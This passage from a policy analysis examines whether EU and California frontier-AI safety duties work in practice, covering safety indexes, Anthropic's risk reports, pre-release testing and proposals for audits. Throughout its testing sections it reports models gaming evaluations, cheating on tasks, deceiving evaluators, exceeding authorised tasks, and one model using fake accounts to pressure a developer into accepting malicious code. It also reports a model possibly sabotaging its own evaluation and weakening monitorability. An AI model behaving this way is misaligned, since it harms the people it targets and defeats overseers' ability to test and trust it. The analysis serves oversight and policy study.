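Agreement would probably be easiest to reach on the least demanding duties. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks, and its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. OpenAI wants to build on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the company's June 2026 proposal to write them into federal law, and Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presents the states' work as groundwork for a "US-led global framework".

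That would be a gain for countries with no such rules. But if the EU accepted the state laws as equivalent, it would give up its duties on harmful manipulation, its confidential model reports and its reports of stolen weights.

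## How well do the duties work in practice?

Developers have published fuller safety documents as the EU and US duties have taken effect. But a document can comply with the law and still be wrong about the risk, and a test run honestly can fail to predict what a model does after release. The evidence is limited because SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months and the EU could not enforce its rules until August 2026.

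### Do companies comply on paper?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine AI companies on safety. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public material and survey answers up to 3 June and grouped them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

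| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The last two columns, which cover ten of the 37 indicators, are closest to the legal duties on documents and testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. The index found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. California's SB 53 doesn't require numerical thresholds or independent audits, so a framework can lack both and still comply. The Code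 of Practice is stricter about thresholds because it requires measurable risk tiers.

Mistral came last even though it has signed the whole Code. It may still have complied, because the Code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office but to publish a summary only when necessary. Mistral also did not return the institute's survey, so the experts had little information to grade.

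The index counts whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. None of these laws requires either, so a company's grade does not show whether it has met its legal duties. The experts also chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

Narrower checks have found specific gaps. The European Commission found in August that some providers had not published the required summary of training content. OpenAI's public framework has no finished risk tiers for manipulation. In 2025, the institute compared eight developers' practices with the Code. That comparison was closer to a compliance study than the index is, but it covered only how testers draw out a model's abilities.

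Outsiders can spot a missing framework more easily than a missing incident report. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the Act covers, so the missing report is not necessarily a violation.

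Companies can also comply while promising less. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. SB 53 allows companies to weaken such pledges as long as they publish and justify any material change to the framework the law requires.

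### Do the documents tell the truth about risk?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) provides the best evidence because METR read both the public and private versions. The report is 186 pages long, far more than SB 53 requires, and one section covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

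According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Calling that "less than two" is accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, though it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

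METR's own estimate is uncertain too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Across that range, a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace takes between about nine months and four. A reader of the August report could not have known that the range was so wide.

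Anthropic probably did not break SB 53 with this wording. The law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but protects those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could cite its central estimate in its defense. A prosecutor would have to argue that omitting the private caveat misled the public and that a statement about the speed of research is a statement about catastrophic risk.

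The public might not have learned of the acceleration from the documents that state law requires companies to publish. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Only the data on unreleased models rules this out. Transparency reports cover deployed models, and California keeps the summaries of internal use it receives confidential.

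Anthropic's earlier reports have a mixed record:

- In a March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)).
- The February report's argument about automated research overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before research is fully automated, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR went on to measure that acceleration in the autumn.
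- The February report was also too favourable about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and downgraded its February verdict (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). The gap lasted 11 months, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not noticed it earlier.

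The filter gap looks like an honest mistake, but even an honest company will publish an inaccurate report if it does not know its filters are off. An auditor could have caught the gap by checking whether the filters were running, but might have missed it if they only compared the report with the company's own records.

None of this shows that Anthropic is less truthful than its competitors, because it publishes more and so gives critics more to check. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His approval assumes that the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot verify.

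### Do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

A test is a poor guide to a model's later behaviour if the model recognises the test and acts differently as a result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)).

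Given the 96% figure, evaluators can no longer assume the model took the situation to be real, so they have to find out how much its suspicion of a test affected what it did. The figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, since a model can raise the possibility of a test and still do what it would have done anyway.

Anthropic came closer to measuring that. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal signals, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. AISI and Anthropic used different tests and definitions, so the 43% and the 96% do not contradict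 each other.

But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the model chose the honest option only because it suspected a test, the results make it look more honest than it is.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

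The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one artificial environment. Still, if a company's framework allowed release only below a 10% cheating rate, Fable 5.2 would pass with the extra line and fail without it.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a real developer to accept malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning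 mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better in the same kind of test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from better recognition of tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whether the newer models are safe, and the test scores alone cannot show which is correct.

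UK AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A model that completes a difficult hacking task may have exploited a flaw in the test, so its score can overstate its ability.

### What this does to a duty to evaluate

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate systemic-risk models with state-of-the-art tools, but even a diligent evaluation can reveal little about a model that recognises when it is being tested. The Code goes further than Article 55, and Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, connects this problem to three of the Code's requirements: scientific rigour in evaluations, minimising the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, and a safety margin that allows for uncertainty.

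A signatory whose model suspects it is being tested 96% of the time would therefore struggle to defend a report that gave only the pass rate. The signatory could rerun the tests without the clues that they are tests, inspect the model's internal signals, or widen its margin. A margin of a few percentage points would not be enough if a company measured a 7% rate and had evidence that the true rate could be five times higher.

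State law has no comparable requirements. A large frontier developer in California can leave evaluation awareness out of its summary of results unless its framework promises otherwise or the omission makes the summary misleading. Anthropic voluntarily acknowledged in its August report, as a limitation of its case, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts evaluations of loss of control the most, because they measure what the model will choose to do. Unless the model hides its ability, its suspicion matters less in evaluations of biological weapons risk, which mainly measure what it can do when skilled people push it.

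Monitoring after release, the obvious backup, is weakening too. Companies commonly use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make this possible and found many declining, some faster than they expected. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that developers keep models' reasoning readable, because much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading it. It also warns that developers have used models to help debug the systems that test them, which gives a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own evaluation.

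### Did law or company policy stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

Testing can still stop a release, as it did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

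OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided to hold the model back, citing its own policy. No regulator ordered it to do so. The Code could have required the same outcome, because a signatory may not release a model whose systemic risk it judges unacceptable, and deception bears directly on loss of control. But that ban would have applied only after OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable. In California, releasing the model would have been a violation only if OpenAI's legal framework ruled it out.

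The law may still have influenced the decision. By late September the Commission had sent formal questions to providers and publicly mentioned recalls, and OpenAI was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face breach. Releasing a model that had just failed an internal test of whether it stayed within its instructions would have been hard to explain to the AI Office. This suggests that the law made the result harder to ignore, but it does not show that the law was the deciding factor.

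Companies that set their own standards can usually also waive them. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can override its Safety Advisory Group, a power the AI Safety Index recommends removing. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Passing the tests a second time is reassuring only if the new model behaves better and has not just become better at recognising tests.

In June 2026 the US government restricted models on national security grounds, using export-control law, which is unrelated to safety frameworks or transparency reports. CSIS reports that a directive of 12 June blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, while the Future of Life Institute says the government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its public release.

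### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of disclosure see it as the safest first step. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* argues that transparency has fewer downsides than other rules and is more likely to win broad support. The think tank's proposals include disclosing the capabilities of models still in development, which would address the blind spot METR's work exposed. Legislators can also write a disclosure rule without knowing which safeguards work, which helps when the best tests change every few months.

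Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal law. It identifies four gaps:

1. **Verification.** Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
2. **Standards.** A company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.
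3. **Updating.** The law can become outdated, and Congress changes statutes much more slowly than California does.
4. **Emergencies.** A company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

The first two gaps exist in current law, and the filter gap and the weakened pause pledges are examples of what can go wrong. The last two would matter more in a federal law than they do in California. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a remedy that combines government examinations with audits by accredited private firms that the government assigns. Developers would also report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far they had automated their own research. Under such a rule, officials would have seen the private estimate that Anthropic left out of its public report.

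Stanford Law School reaches a similar conclusion from the text of the law. It rates SB 53 as partly aligned with three of its ten principles, vaguely aligned with five and not aligned with two. On transparency, it finds the volume of disclosure strong but objects that nothing checks whether readers understand the disclosures. The analysis did not examine how companies behave, so it cannot show whether the law has changed anything.

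Third Way's *Check Before Launch* goes furthest, proposing that the government vet models before release. Companies would no longer judge themselves, but a government test is no better than a company's if the model recognises both as tests. The think tank accepts that any such system would need a properly funded CAISI.

Industry objects that the EU duties cost too much and leave companies too little freedom. CSIS observes that developers favour flexible frameworks that let them decide according to their own products and business models, but it doesn't take this to mean that they want to do as little as possible. More generally, Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers regulating the uses of AI feasible but argues that the structure of global competition weakens traditional regulation of its development.

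Delaying a model's release probably costs a developer more than the paperwork does. Suppose 30 people spend four weeks testing a model at $10,000 per person per week, which costs $1.2 million. If the model would earn $520 million a year, a four-week delay postpones $40 million in revenue, more than 30 times the cost of the testing. But a careful developer would do much of that testing even if no law required it. The objection about cost is strong only if the EU's rules add weeks that the developer would not otherwise have spent.

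### What evidence would separate these views?

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is a good start | Outsiders find broken promises in public documents, and companies correct them | Frameworks get vaguer with each revision |
| Disclosure needs verification | Auditors find serious failures that the public documents did not reveal | Auditors find little that outsiders had missed |
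| The EU version costs too much | The Code delays releases without changing any safety decision | Tests that only the Code requires lead to new safeguards |
| The government should vet models | Official testers predict behaviour after release better than developers do | Models recognise official tests just as easily |

The first Illinois audits, due from 2028, will provide some evidence of how well the duties work, by showing whether auditors find failures that nobody had noticed. Researchers can already compare successive versions of each framework and count how many firm commitments became optional. Companies that complain about the Code's burden could publish how many days it delayed a release and what the extra tests found.

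The easiest question to study directly is whether tests predict behaviour, because a developer can record a forecast before release and check it afterwards. Suppose a developer predicts that an agent will exceed its instructions in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks, then monitors a million tasks after release and finds 500 violations, or 5 in 10,000. Because monitors miss some cases, the true rate is at least five times the predicted maximum. Repeating this comparison across many models would show regulators which tests deserve weight in a model report. None of the laws requires a developer to publish such a comparison.

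Measuring the effect of the laws themselves is harder. Within eight months, SB 53 took effect, the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and several developers' models broke into other organisations' systems. If companies are more careful in 2027 than in 2025, that comparison alone could not show which of these events was the cause. Comparing developers just above California's $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it would be more informative, though very few companies train models large enough for SB 53 to apply.
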